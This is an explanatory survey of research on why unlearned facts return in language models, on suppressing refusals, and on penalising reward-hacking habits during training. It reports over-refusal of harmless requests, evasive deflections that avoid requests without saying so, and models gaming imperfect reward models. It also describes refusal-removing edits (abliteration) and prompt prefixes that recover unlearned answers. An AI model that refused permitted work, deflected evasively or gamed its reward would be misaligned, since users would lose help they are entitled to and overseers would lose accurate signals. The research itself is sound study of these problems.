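The Harry Potter result suggests that a fact returns when the new data concerns the same subject. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark by Hu and several co-authors, seemed to confirm this. It sorts further training data into three levels of relevance. For questions about Harry Potter, the most relevant data describes Harry, the next level covers wizards and magic in general, and the least relevant is "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text. More of the forgotten answers came back when the data was more relevant.

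*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in this comparison. The benchmark trains the model for a fixed number of passes over each dataset, so larger datasets produce more weight updates. The ranking may therefore reflect the amount of training rather than the subject of the data. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single measurement at the end can miss the peak. On one benchmark, data from the middle level of relevance produced more recovery than the most relevant data after two steps, but less by the end.

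Researchers repeated the tests with the same number of training steps for every dataset, measured recovery at each step and took the highest value. Most of the advantage of relevant data disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, filler text brought back about as much as passages about Harry. On the other two benchmarks, filler did worse than relevant text, so the subject of the text may still matter somewhat.

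Yoon and colleagues propose that what matters most is the form of the sentences. They measure how similar two texts are by counting d, the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one into the other:

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer text)

One experiment tested the effects of a question's form and subject separately, using a Llama 2 7B model that had unlearned ten authors from the TOFU dataset. The target questions gave details such as an author's birthplace and date of birth, and asked for the author's full name. One set of further training data contained other questions about the same authors, and its average similarity to the target questions was 0.23. The other set contained questions about different authors' full names, in nearly the same words as the target questions, and its average similarity was 0.45.

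The table shows how often the missing names came back in one series of runs. The last column is for a control model that had never been trained on the ten authors and then received the same further training.

| Steps of further training | Same authors | Same sentence form | Control, either dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

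There were only about ten target questions, so the difference between 70% and 80% is a single name, but the difference between the two datasets is clear. It is surprising because the same-author data contained the missing names and the same-form data contained none of them. One same-author example asked where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born and gave the answer, Kuwait City. The target question asked for the same connection in reverse, and this training didn't help the model answer it.

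Under all three unlearning methods, training on data in the same form brought back more names than training on same-author data. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-form data restored names within a few updates, while the same-author data restored none. Results were similar for negative preference optimisation. The third method, SCRUB, trains a model to stay close to the original model on material it should keep and to diverge from the original on the forget set. It suppressed the names soonest, but the same-form data then brought all of them back.

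The experiment doesn't fully separate the form of a question from the kind of fact it asks for, because both the target questions and the same-form data ask for authors' names. In one test, Yoon and colleagues kept the sentences of a biochemistry article but replaced the key terms with nonsense, so that an enzyme's motif became "basilican". About 24 steps of training on this text restored almost all the forgotten information. However, the text still contained the enzyme's name and several technical phrases, so it wasn't completely unrelated to the original subject.

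Sentence form also can't be the whole explanation. Deeb and Roger made the model unlearn facts written as plain statements, then retrained it on multiple-choice questions, and most of the facts from its original training still returned. The similarity score is also a crude measure. On the Harry Potter benchmark, filler text scored 0.18 and passages about Harry scored 0.19, so a score near 0.2 may mean only that both texts use the Latin alphabet.

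### Unlearning the start of the answer

A long answer offers unlearning an easy way to succeed on paper. The probability of an answer such as "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" is a product:

p(answer) = p(opening words) × p(name | opening words)

Suppose a model gives the opening words of an answer a probability of 0.9, and the rest a probability of 0.9 given that opening. Training can push the probability of the whole answer below one in a million just by making the opening words extremely unlikely. The model then no longer starts the answer on its own, but it can still finish it if a prompt supplies the opening words.

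Yoon and colleagues tested this by starting the unlearned model's answer with "The full name of the author is". The model then completed the sentence with the right name about 90% of the time, without further training. This is direct evidence of masking. It also explains why training on questions about other authors' names is so effective at bringing back the unlearned name. Those questions teach the model to begin its answers with the same words again, and it then completes them with the right name.

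The proposed remedy is to rewrite the questions in the forget set before unlearning. GPT-4o gave each question a different structure, which lowered the forget set's similarity to the same-form data from 0.45 to 0.22. The answers stayed the same. Because the questions no longer shared one pattern, unlearning had to lower the probability of the names as well as the opening words. After 50 steps of unlearning on the rewritten set, further training on the same-form data recovered nothing. Supplying the opening words recovered 30% of the names after 25 steps of unlearning and none after more steps.

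Rewriting the forget set also damaged the model less, since unlearning took fewer steps. An average of three scores on the authors it should remember rose from 0.16 with the original set to 0.31 with the rewritten one. The model was still badly damaged, with a probability score of only 0.06 for correct answers about those authors.

The relearning test favours the remedy because the further training data matched the old questions rather than the rewritten ones. A fairer test would also use new data that resembles the rewritten questions. The test with the opening words doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the names themselves became harder to recover.

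### Reversing the edit or learning by a new route

An unlearned fact could return because further training reverses a shallow edit, or because the model learns the fact again in a new way. Telling these apart requires knowing where in the weights the fact is stored, which nobody can establish precisely for a large language model. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used two-layer networks small enough for their weights to be interpreted directly.

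Each network learned to recognise a logical formula made of several clauses. A typical clause is true when four particular inputs are all on, and the formula is true when at least one clause is. The first layer's weights show which inputs the network groups into each clause, so a clause can stand in for a fact. The researchers used three methods to erase one clause. Gradient ascent works as it does in language models. The task vector method trains a network further on the clause, then subtracts the change in weights from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network to copy the old one, using only data without the clause.

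The table shows how often each network became able to detect the clause again within 60 passes through the new data. The median number of passes is in brackets.

| Erasure method | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100% (7) | 100% (9) | 46% (37) |
| Task vector | 100% (10) | 100% (10) | 83% (14) |
| Distillation | 100% (17) | 0% | 0% |

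The last column is the equivalent of benign relearning. Data without the clause can't teach it from scratch, so any recovery must come from what erasure left behind. Gradient ascent and the task vector method had hardly changed the weights that encoded the clause, whereas the distilled network's weights did not resemble the original ones. A distilled network could still learn the clause from scratch when trained on data about that clause alone, but it needed about twice as many passes as the other networks. When the data covered all the clauses, it did not relearn the erased one within 60 passes.

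Kodama and colleagues then tested whether the recovery reversed the erasure or was random drift that happened to undo a small edit. They compared the direction the weights moved during further training with the line they had moved along during erasure. On average, between 91% and 100% of the movement lay along that line, compared with about 42% expected for movement in a random direction in a clause with four inputs.

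The result supports the view that further training reverses the unlearning, but it may be flawed because all the inputs in a clause do the same job. Any training might therefore raise or lower their weights together, and two such changes would lie along the same line even if neither undid the other. The recovery from data without the clause is stronger evidence of reversal.

*When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) suggests why training on other facts would reverse an edit, though it studies knowledge-graph embeddings rather than language models. These models store each person, place or thing as a list of numbers and use the lists to predict which facts are true. To make such a model forget that someone works for a company, an unlearning method changes the numbers for both the person and the company. This also makes the model less accurate on other true facts about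 them. Later training on those facts repairs the numbers, which also restores the forgotten fact.

### Editing the input embeddings

If facts return because unlearning leaves part of their representation intact, editing more of that representation should make unlearning harder to reverse. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. According to *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026), most unlearning methods change only later layers, so the embedding of "Hogwarts" still encodes its link to Harry Potter.

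Their method, EMBER, writes each embedding e as a sum of features that small groups of tokens share. It then finds the features F linked to the unwanted concept and subtracts them:

e_new = e − δ × Σ (y_i × z_i), for each feature i in F

Here z_i is a feature's direction, y_i is how strongly the token has it, and δ sets the strength of the edit. For any one concept, EMBER changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary.

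The researchers erased 18 concepts, including Harry Potter and the Second World War, then fine-tuned each model on a few paragraphs about the concept. The table shows accuracy on four-option questions about the concept, where guessing gives 25%. CRISP and SNMF are other methods that edit the later layers.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: after erasure | After relearning | Gemma 2 2B: after erasure | After relearning |
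|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | – | 73% | – |
| RMU | 23% | 70% | 43% | 56% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22% | 47% | 30% | 47% |
| CRISP | 37% | 76% | 33% | 55% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 27% | 52% | 29% | 42% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29% | 35% | 38% | about 44% |

On Llama, RMU alone had already reduced accuracy to chance, and EMBER barely changed it. After relearning, though, EMBER made a 23-point difference, so testing only before relearning would have missed nearly all of its benefit.

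The relearning text was about the erased concept, so this isn't benign relearning in the strict sense, and some of the recovery may be ordinary learning. EMBER could also slow recovery without removing more knowledge. If the embedding of "Hogwarts" has lost most of its meaning, the model may learn less easily from any paragraph about Hogwarts, true or not. Teaching invented facts about Hogwarts to both the edited model and an unedited one would show whether the edited model learns them more slowly.

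### Comparison with a model that never saw the data

Deeb and Roger point out that relearning speed has no natural baseline. A model may recover a fact after 20 training steps because the fact was in the weights all along, or because it is easy to learn, especially for a model that already knows the subject well. A control like the one in the TOFU experiment separates the two. Fazel and colleagues give a retrained model the same further training as the unlearned one and define leakage as

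leakage = (rise in the unlearned model's score) − (rise in the retrained model's score)

For example, if an unlearned model's accuracy rises from 10% to 60% and the control's rises from 10% to 40%, only the 20-point difference between them counts as a failure to forget.

The size of this correction depends on the facts. In the TOFU experiment, the control recovered no names, so every name that came back is evidence of retention. In a knowledge graph, facts help to predict one another, so the retrained model recovers some of the forgotten ones. A model treated with one recent unlearning method at first ranked the forgotten facts almost as low as the retrained model did. With further training, it still regained more than the retrained model, and the difference was about as large as the amount that unlearning had removed.

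Slow relearning doesn't prove that a fact was removed, because some methods simply make a model hard to fine-tune. Deeb and Roger tested one of these, RepNoise, with a wide range of training settings and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) describes a similar hidden trace, where earlier safety training speeds up later safety training even after the visible effects of the earlier training have faded.

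*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly that models with nearly identical outputs can have different weights. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until their outputs were nearly indistinguishable and the bilingual model appeared to have unlearned Korean almost perfectly. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the bilingual model learned the language much faster than the English-only model.

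A third model was also trained to copy the same probabilities, starting from random weights. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The pattern was the same in an arithmetic experiment, where the models had to forget multiplication and division. The difference between the two copies must therefore come from their starting weights.

### Filtering the data or starting from new weights

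The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. Software searched the training documents for blacklisted words, and the strictest filter removed every document with at least two matches, which was about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

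The filtered models resisted relearning the removed subject during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about it, and they showed no measurable loss of other abilities. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. This test was much harsher than benign relearning because the new text contained the material the filter had removed.

Filtering works only if developers know what to remove before training, so it can't help with a deletion request that arrives later. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that no defence they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying such information. The models were also fairly weak, and even the unfiltered one answered only about half of the four-option test questions correctly.

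Lee and colleagues apply an ordinary unlearning method to a trained model, then distill the result by training a second model, which starts with random weights, to copy its outputs. In their language and arithmetic tests, the copies relearned the forgotten material much more slowly than the unlearned models did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

Training a copy from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing it by distillation:

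damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the model starts again from random weights. Larger values of α made relearning slower but increased the computing power needed for the repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80% of the computing power.

The method has worked less well on a larger model. When the team removed weapons-related knowledge from Gemma 2 2B, the model relearned it more slowly, but its general knowledge scores fell by nearly five points. Other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute this to too little repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

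Distillation also doesn't remove substitute answers. If an unlearned model still answers "She mainly writes in English", its copy will learn to give that answer too. A copy trained only on outputs can't inherit knowledge that never affects those outputs, but it learns whatever the unlearned model still expresses. In the arithmetic test, the model unlearned with RMU still got 6.8% of the forbidden problems right, compared with 1.3% for the best method, and its copy was less resistant to relearning.

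## Refusals that change their wording

Developers suppress refusals as well as words and facts. A refusal is a reply that declines the user's request, often opening with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Companies train models to refuse requests for dangerous help, but the models can then also refuse harmless requests that sound similar. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a model that refused to explain how to blow up a balloon as well as how to blow up a house. Needless refusals make a model less useful, so developers try to reduce them while keeping the justified ones.

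Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to sharpen an old kitchen knife. The table shows five possible replies.

| Reply | Stock phrase | Helps |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with sharpening weapons." | Yes | No |
| "Old knives often have a story. Have you thought of framing it?" | No | No |
| "It depends on the knife. Choose a suitable tool and take care." | No | No |
| "Hold the blade at 20 degrees to a wet whetstone and draw it across." | No | Yes |
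| "I'm sorry it's so blunt! Hold the blade at 20 degrees to a wet whetstone." | Yes | Yes |

The second reply changes the subject and the third is too vague to use. Both are deflections, which avoid a request without openly refusing it. If a developer penalises "I'm sorry, but I can't", deflections are an obvious substitute. Deflections are arguably worse for the user, because an open refusal at least lets them know to look elsewhere.

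### Counting refusals

Refusals can be counted by searching replies for stock phrases or by having a judge model read and classify each reply. The phrase search takes less compute. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, compared both methods with human labels on 50 replies to harmful requests. The phrase search produced no false positives but found only 36% of the refusals, while the judge model found 84%. The accuracy figures imply that 25 of the replies were refusals, so the phrase search found 9 and the judge model found 21.

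A judge also needs a definition of refusal that covers deflection. Kim and Kim told theirs to watch for "pseudo-compliance", meaning partial refusals and overly cautious replies, and not to count it as a real answer. Its labels agreed closely with human ones, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

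A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compares the two ways of counting refusals on abliterated models, which have been edited to refuse less. Young gave each model 972 harmful prompts, searched the replies for 33 stock phrases, and had a judge model, WildGuard, classify the same replies. The table shows the results for the original models and for the edited models in the main comparison.

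| | Original models | Edited models |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals by phrase search | 82.8% | 42.0% |
| Refusals by judge | 80.2% | 32.3% |
| Refusals by phrase search only | 5.5% | 19.0% |
| Refusals by judge only | 2.9% | 9.2% |
| Kappa | 0.73 | 0.40 |

The phrase search counted more refusals in the edited models than the judge did, although Young had expected it to count too few. The excess came mainly from phrases that appeared after the first 100 tokens. Some of those replies may have given the requested help and added a disclaimer. When Young searched only the first 100 tokens, the refusal rate was 33.8%, close to the judge's 32.3%. But the two methods could still disagree about many individual replies, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

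Replies that only the judge classified as refusals are the best place to look for deflection. They rose from 2.9% to 9.2% of all replies, even though refusals overall became much rarer. The rise could mean that some open refusals turned into deflections, but the judge may also have misclassified more replies from edited models. Nobody checked these replies by hand. In an earlier test that Young cites, WildGuard agreed only moderately with human labels (kappa 0.61), though phrase matching did worse (0.37).

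Dang and Ngo (2026) describe a clearer case in *Centered Ablation*. After they altered Google's Gemma 2 9B, its replies to 240 harmful requests no longer opened with a refusal, but 116 still deflected, for example by saying "Here's the thing" and then explaining why the request was harmful. Only about 14% of the replies gave the harmful help. Someone who read only the first words would have concluded that the model had stopped refusing.

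### Training without the refusal sentence

In their main experiment, Kim and Kim suppressed the refusal sentence in a model's training data. They split each model answer to a harmful request into a refusal sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons that followed. They then trained copies of the same base model, each on a different version of 256 such answers plus 1,024 ordinary examples. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with figures from two tests in each cell. The harmless requests sounded dangerous.

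| Training answers to harmful requests | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence and reasons | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| Refusal sentence only | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and reasons | 2%, 4% | 44%, 46% |
| One of 15 refusal sentences and reasons | 2%, 2% | 55%, 55% |
| Reasons only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 4%, 5% | 80%, 72% |

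When the refusal sentence was suppressed, the model still declined nearly all the harmful requests, but in different words. When asked how to blow up a house, it replied that this was illegal and dangerous and suggested professional help for problems with the home. A search for refusal phrases could easily count that reply as an answer. For many of the harmless requests, the model stopped refusing and gave real help. The judge didn't accept pseudo-compliance, so deflections are unlikely to explain much of that gain.

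The words of refusal weren't the whole problem, because the opening "Thank you for asking!", which doesn't mention refusing, caused nearly as many needless refusals as the refusal sentence did. Kim and Kim conclude that a fixed opening teaches the model to associate that opening with superficial cues, such as the word "kill". In a further test, they added the refusal sentence only to training answers where the request contained one particular word. When the word was "shoot", the number of harmless "shoot" requests that the model answered fell from 44 out of 50 (88%) to 36 (72%). Harmless requests with three of the other four words were hardly affected.

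Leaving out the refusal sentence slightly raised the share of harmful requests answered on one of the two tests, from 2% to 6%. On four other tests, which included prompts written to get around safety training, the model trained on reasons alone answered an average of 20% of harmful requests, compared with 21% for the model also trained on the refusal sentence.

### One mechanism or several

If a single mechanism produced every refusal, suppressing one kind should affect the others too. According to Young, Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in the activations largely controlled refusal in 13 chat models. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it made them refuse less.

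In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) argue that this account is incomplete. They studied eleven categories of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories included harmful requests, requests for professional advice, incomplete questions, tasks beyond a model's abilities, questions that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that a model refuses by mistake.

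For each category, they found a direction in the activations that distinguished those requests from ordinary ones. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, or angles of about 53 to 66 degrees. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to the directions for incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities.

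Although the directions differed, Gemma refused about equally often whichever one was strengthened. It refused at least 92% of the requests it was supposed to refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Rates this high leave little room for the directions' effects to differ, so this is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker settings and report the same general pattern. One exception was Alibaba's Qwen 7B, where the direction for incomplete questions produced refusals only about half the time.

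The style of the refusals did differ. One direction made the model stress that it wasn't human, another made it say briefly that it didn't understand, and others produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found a small core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a larger number specific to one or a few kinds. They conclude that the directions mainly affect how a model refuses, rather than whether it does.

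This suggests why a ban on one style of refusal might fail. If the ban affects only the features for that style, the common core could still lead the model to decline in another. For example, a model penalised for moralising might claim not to understand the question. Joad and colleagues didn't test such a ban, but they found that when they suppressed the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

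Reasoning models can also carry a refusal in their written reasoning. Yang, Meier and colleagues studied a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. Changing only the activations or only the written reasoning left more than half of the refusals in place. The researchers conclude that both carry the refusal and that the reasoning can partly rebuild it when the activations change. A ban on "I'm sorry" in the final answer would affect neither the activations nor the reasoning, much as a ban on "wait" can leave a model's checking intact. The study covered only one model and doesn't show which parts of the reasoning mattered.

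### Safe completions

A developer who wants fewer refusals can also choose in advance what the model does instead. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier models had learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend, which made their behaviour depend too much on wording. For example, o3 gave full technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material when the question sounded neutral, but refused the same request when it sounded slightly more suspicious.

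Safe-completion training judges the reply instead of the user's intent. The model first learns from examples to choose between three kinds of reply. It can answer fully, give general information without dangerous details, or decline with a brief reason and a safer alternative. Reinforcement learning then rewards each reply by

reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a safe overview scores 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the overview. Helpfulness includes clear explanations and useful alternatives, so a refusal that offers them earns more than a bare one. An evasive reply should earn little, but only if the reward model recognises the evasion.

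OpenAI tested the method on two pairs of models. The first pair differed only in their safety training. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differ in many other ways. Human reviewers compared their replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, some of them harmless.

| Model | Replies rated safe | Rated more helpful than the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
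| Controlled pair: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair gives good evidence that safe completions were more helpful without being less safe overall. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's safety policy, so they weren't simply checking whether the models followed it.

A separate test used models to grade replies to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. In the controlled pair, helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of this gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal 1 and a reply that offers safety education but no direct help 2. The gain was small on harmless requests, where needless refusals matter most.

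Safe completions also made the remaining failures less serious. On prompts related to biological weapons, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled pair, the one exception to the general pattern was a slight fall in safety on malicious requests, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

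A search for refusal phrases can count a safe completion as a refusal. GPT-5's reply to the pyrotechnics question began "Sorry—I can't help with detailed, actionable instructions", then pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. Unlike a deflection, the reply made clear what it was leaving out. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on such replies, and its method aims to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests a model refuses.

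### Political refusals in R1 1776

Some developers want to remove a class of refusals that another company trained into a model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with public weights, declines many questions about topics sensitive to the Chinese government. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), some of this behaviour comes from filters in DeepSeek's official app and the rest from the model's weights. Running the model outside the app therefore removes only part of the censorship.

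The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions on censored topics and called the result R1 1776. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that Perplexity identified about 300 such topics and built a training set of 40,000 prompts about them. In *R1 1776*, Perplexity describes testing the new model on more than 1,000 examples, with both people and judge models looking for evasive or overly sanitised replies. This was sensible because counting stock phrases would have missed both kinds of reply.

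In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. At full precision, the model answered questions on the political topics they examined. When asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, for example, it described pro-democracy demonstrations led mainly by students, intellectuals and workers instead of refusing.

But when the researchers stored the same model's weights at 8-bit precision, it refused ten groups of topics that the full-precision version had answered. Its reply about Tiananmen Square was again "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question", with no reasoning before it. Rounding the weights gives a model no new information about which topics to avoid, so the tendency to refuse them must have survived Perplexity's training. This affected users because Perplexity's service was running the 8-bit version,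 while its developers had tested the full-precision one. The company had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

These accounts document direct answers and a relapse, but they don't show that R1 1776 replaced its refusals with subtler evasions. Rager and colleagues looked for refusals, so they could have missed a fluent answer that left out the important facts.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, studied models that describe images. They counted open refusals separately from replies that advanced the Chinese government's account of a subject. A reply that called detention facilities in Xinjiang "vocational training centers", for example, would count as the second kind, even though it contains no refusal phrase. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, open refusals became rarer and replies of the second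 kind became more common. Two judge models labelled the replies, and human experts mostly agreed with the labels on a sample of 200.

Yang, Liu and colleagues describe this as censorship moving from refusal to reframing. But a model that refuses to describe a picture has little opportunity to slant the description, so fewer refusals could produce more slanted replies even if the tendency to slant stayed the same. Suppose a model refuses 30% of requests and slants a fifth of its answers, so 14% of all its replies are slanted. If it stops refusing and still slants a fifth of its answers, that share rises to 20%. Comparing the share of its answers that each model slants, leaving out refusals, would help separate this effect from a real change in tendency. The comparison wouldn't show that suppressing refusals caused the slant, because the generations also differ in size and design.

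## Penalising bad habits during training

Developers can also discourage a habit during reinforcement learning, by giving a lower reward to answers that show it. A program can set the reward when the task is a mathematics problem, but it can't judge the quality of a short story or a counselor's reply. For such tasks developers often use a reward model, which learns from pairs of answers that people have compared. It gives each answer a score r, and the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer:

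p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

An answer that scores one point more than another should therefore win 73% of the time.

These predictions are imperfect, so an answer can earn a high score without being good. *RubricArmor* (2026) defines reward hacking as raising an imperfect score in a way that lowers the quality it is meant to measure. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that true quality typically rises at first, then declines as training continues. The reward that favoured goblins in OpenAI's models shows how a harmless-looking preference can spread this way.

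*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained against checklists. Its answers became more complete but less concise, less accurate and worse overall. The checklist grader preferred them to the original model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the checklist preferred the original's on 78.4%. About 90% of the checklist's weight rewarded mentioning something, so the model could raise its score by adding material.

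### What a penalty does to the reward

The simplest remedy is to subtract points for each bad habit:

r = r(RM) − λ × (number of penalties triggered)

Here r(RM) is the reward model's score, and λ is the size of each penalty. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to one prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

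Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to replies with casual openings, and a developer subtracts 0.5 from the score of each reply that starts with "Okay". The table shows a group of three replies.

| Opening | Score | Compared with average | Score with penalty | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Okay, so" | 1.0 | +0.13 | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| "Got it." | 0.9 | +0.03 | 0.9 | +0.20 |
| No casual opening | 0.7 | −0.17 | 0.7 | 0 |

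The breadth of a penalty matters as much as its size. The penalty here discourages "Okay" but encourages "Got it", because the reward model still gives casual openings higher scores. If the penalty covered both, only the reply without a casual opening would score above average.

A penalty also needs to start before a habit appears in every reply. If every reply in a group starts with "Okay", the penalty lowers all their rewards equally and has no effect on training. Habits can spread quickly enough for this to be a problem. In almost all the runs in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shortcut's frequency rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after hacking began. The exception was a rigid format that was hard for the small model to produce, which suggests that the most likely substitutes are habits a model can already produce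 easily.

### How Dynalize finds and penalises habits

Developers can't write penalties in advance for habits they haven't seen. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, introduce Dynalize, which writes them during training:

1. At each step, the model in training writes 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, and the reward model scores them.
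2. Every five steps, a larger model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of these answers along with their scores and the current penalties. It looks for flaws in answers that scored above their group's average, since training already discourages the others.
3. If it finds a flaw in answers to at least two prompts, it writes a penalty describing the flaw so that a judge can check for it in a single reply.
4. A second check rejects the penalty if the list already covers the same behaviour. At most one new penalty enters the list each time.
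5. A smaller judge model checks every answer against the whole list. Each penalty an answer triggers costs it 0.5 points.
6. A penalty leaves the list when none of the answers sampled at a step triggers it.

Baldo and colleagues tested this on two tasks, with 200 training steps each. In the first, a model wrote a counselor's next reply to a patient, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the second, a model wrote short stories, and the reward model was trained on readers' preferences. The researchers measured quality separately from the reward, using MindEval, which rates simulated counseling conversations from 1 to 6, and a creative writing benchmark scored out of 100. The table shows the best result during training and the average over roughly the last 50 steps.

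| Training | Counseling, best | Counseling, end | Stories, best | Stories, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Reward model with Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

At the end of training, the models trained without penalties got higher scores from the reward model, although they did worse on the benchmarks. Part of Dynalize's advantage comes from preventing this decline late in training. A developer who trained without penalties but stopped at the best point would get 3.69 for counseling, which reduces Dynalize's gain from 0.45 to 0.23.

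GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize. But two other judges rated the same counseling conversations and found gaps of 0.46 and 0.64 points at the end of training, at least as large as the gap GLM 5.2 found.

### "Okay" and "galactic"

Without penalties, the share of counseling replies that started with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, it grew the same way until a penalty explicitly covered that opening. The first penalty to mention the word was added to the list at step 47. It described casual filler before a question, with "Nice" and "Okay, so" as examples.

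Five earlier penalties covered other habits, such as stacked questions and long restatements of the patient's words, but none slowed the spread of "Okay". This suggests that each penalty acts mainly on the habit it describes, rather than on a general tendency to write formulaic replies.

In the story task, the model trained without penalties used the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt. Dynalize's closest penalty, added at step 40, described stories that raise the stakes to cosmic extremes. It doesn't mention "galactic", so a model couldn't avoid the penalty just by writing "interstellar" instead. A description like this is much harder to evade than a word ban, if the judge applies it consistently.

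The habits also spread to the models' written reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. In the story task without penalties, the share of reasoning texts that named the prompts' source, an online forum, rose from 1% to 59%.

### Whether variants replaced the penalised habits

Dynalize's list of penalties tended to grow during training. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, but the most common ones persisted at low rates, and Dynalize kept adding new penalties. By step 200, the counseling run had produced 20 penalties.

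Many of these penalties are closely related. Five target explanations that the patient didn't ask for, and two each target restating, hedging and unnecessary reassurance. The first penalty on explanations, at step 25, covers the science behind a simple activity. Later ones cover why a tool was suggested, why a symptom matters and how a technique works. The model may have switched to kinds of explanation that the earlier penalties didn't cover, which would be substitution. But GLM 5.2 may also have described the same habit several times, and the check for duplicates may have missed the repeats. Tracking the share of replies with any unrequested explanation would help distinguish these possibilities.

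The stories show a clearer sign of relapse. Dynalize penalised excessive length at step 25 and had to reintroduce the penalty at step 45. The habit had apparently become rare enough for Dynalize to drop the penalty from its list, and then returned.

One of the counseling replies that Baldo and colleagues print from the end of the Dynalize run opens with "Got it". This may be filler that the model still produces despite the penalty, since the penalty covers casual filler in general, though it looks like a substitute for "Okay". We can't tell from one reply how common it was.

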